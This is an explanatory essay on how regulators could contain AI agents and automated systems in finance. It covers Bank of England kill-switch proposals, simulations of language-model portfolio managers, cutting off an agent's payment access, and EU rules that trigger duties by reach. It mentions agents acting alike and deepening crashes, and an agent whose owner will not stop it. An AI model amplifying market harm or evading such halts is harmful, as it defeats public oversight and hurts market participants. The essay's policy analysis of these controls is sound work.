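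Using several providers is expensive because it requires reserve capacity. A bank with two cloud providers must be able to run everything on either one, so it needs twice the capacity it normally uses. With three providers, any two must be able to carry the full load, so it needs one and a half times its normal capacity. It also has to keep staff who understand all three. And if hundreds of banks move to the same second provider when the first one fails, that provider may run out of capacity.

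### Kill switches for AI agents

Trading firms in Britain and the European Union must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Cancelling them stops new trades but leaves a firm with whatever it has already bought. Regulators are still only studying the idea of a switch that could stop AI agents across a whole market.

In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech given in June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, worried that AI agents might respond alike to the same trigger and so deepen a crash. The Bank was exploring whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could slow or halt a whole market if defective models set off a crash. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation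 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

The Bank of England's main research on the question uses simulations. In a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Its stated aims include comparing these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, finding out what makes them behave alike, and exploring interventions. The project was still under way in June, so it could not yet support any particular design of switch.

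Computer Weekly reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. The Bank rejected the criticism in April and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

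There may still be time to prepare. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in November that firms made only limited use of AI agents in the functions that matter most to financial stability (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee wanted safeguards tied to how much authority firms give agents rather than to the agents' skill. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These detailed results come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

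A switch that halts all AI agents in a market could easily do harm. Suppose that in one minute the agents want to buy $80 million of shares and sell $60 million, while everyone else wants to buy $40 million and sell $60 million. Purchases and sales both total $120 million, so the market balances. If a regulator halts the agents, $60 million of sales meet only $40 million of purchases, and prices fall. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Halting the agents could also threaten that supply. Stopping all trading would avoid this imbalance but leave everyone unable to sell.

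Regulators would also need to know which orders came from AI agents, and which of those agents used the faulty model. Business Quarter's account of the November assessment mentions a related gap in payments, where firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Without such records, a regulator couldn't stop the faulty agents without stopping everyone else too.

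Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, suggests another way to halt agents. Banks and card networks already block payments to enforce sanctions, and they could cut off an AI agent's access to payments in the same way. This could work whatever had gone wrong with the agent, even if its owner refused to stop it. But it would do little to stop an agent that causes harm without spending money, and it would block payments that the agent's honest customers depend on.

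The danger of switching off a system depends on what replaces it. Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. She raised these options for cyberattacks, but a firm with a working backup could also halt a faulty AI system sooner. Operators can sometimes also halt systems gradually. If the million water heaters switched off at random times over half an hour, demand would fall by 100 megawatts a minute instead of three gigawatts at once.

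### Laws triggered by reach

A law can impose duties on a service because many people use it, whatever its capability. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The companies that run them must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. The assessments must cover how recommender systems contribute to the risks. Companies must also reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit.

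A simple program that counts likes therefore falls under the same duties as an advanced model if the platform is large enough. Facebook's 20 million users in Myanmar were more than a third of the population, so a similar rule would have covered Facebook there. An assessment might still have missed what the ranking did, because companies assess themselves first and each examines its own service.

The EU's AI Act uses both capability and reach to define systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing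 operations. The provider of a model with such capabilities must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

The European Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore regulate a modest model that thousands of firms share, but the provider could object that any risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The rule does not apply to Power Peg or a heater timer because they are not general-purpose AI models.

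The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, addresses aggregate hazards in more detail. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and should consider factors such as how many people and businesses use a model, whether many copies can run in parallel, what tools it can reach and how it interacts with other AI systems. The Code treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it grows with reach, moves quickly or can cascade. An assessor who considered these factors would examine some failures that capability tests miss, though an ordinary faulty update might still fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

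None of these duties lets a company see its rivals' systems, so some of the risk is visible only to a public authority or a shared supplier. Since 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers and submit them to regulators, who can then see how many banks depend on the same company. In November 2025, European regulators used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But regulators can't tell from the registers whether two banks' programs would sell at the same moment.

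Reports of near misses could reveal more of that behaviour. In October 2026 the FCA confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. A firm that has a particular near miss once in ten years may dismiss it as a fluke. If 200 firms each have it at that rate, a regulator that collects their reports would receive about 20 a year.
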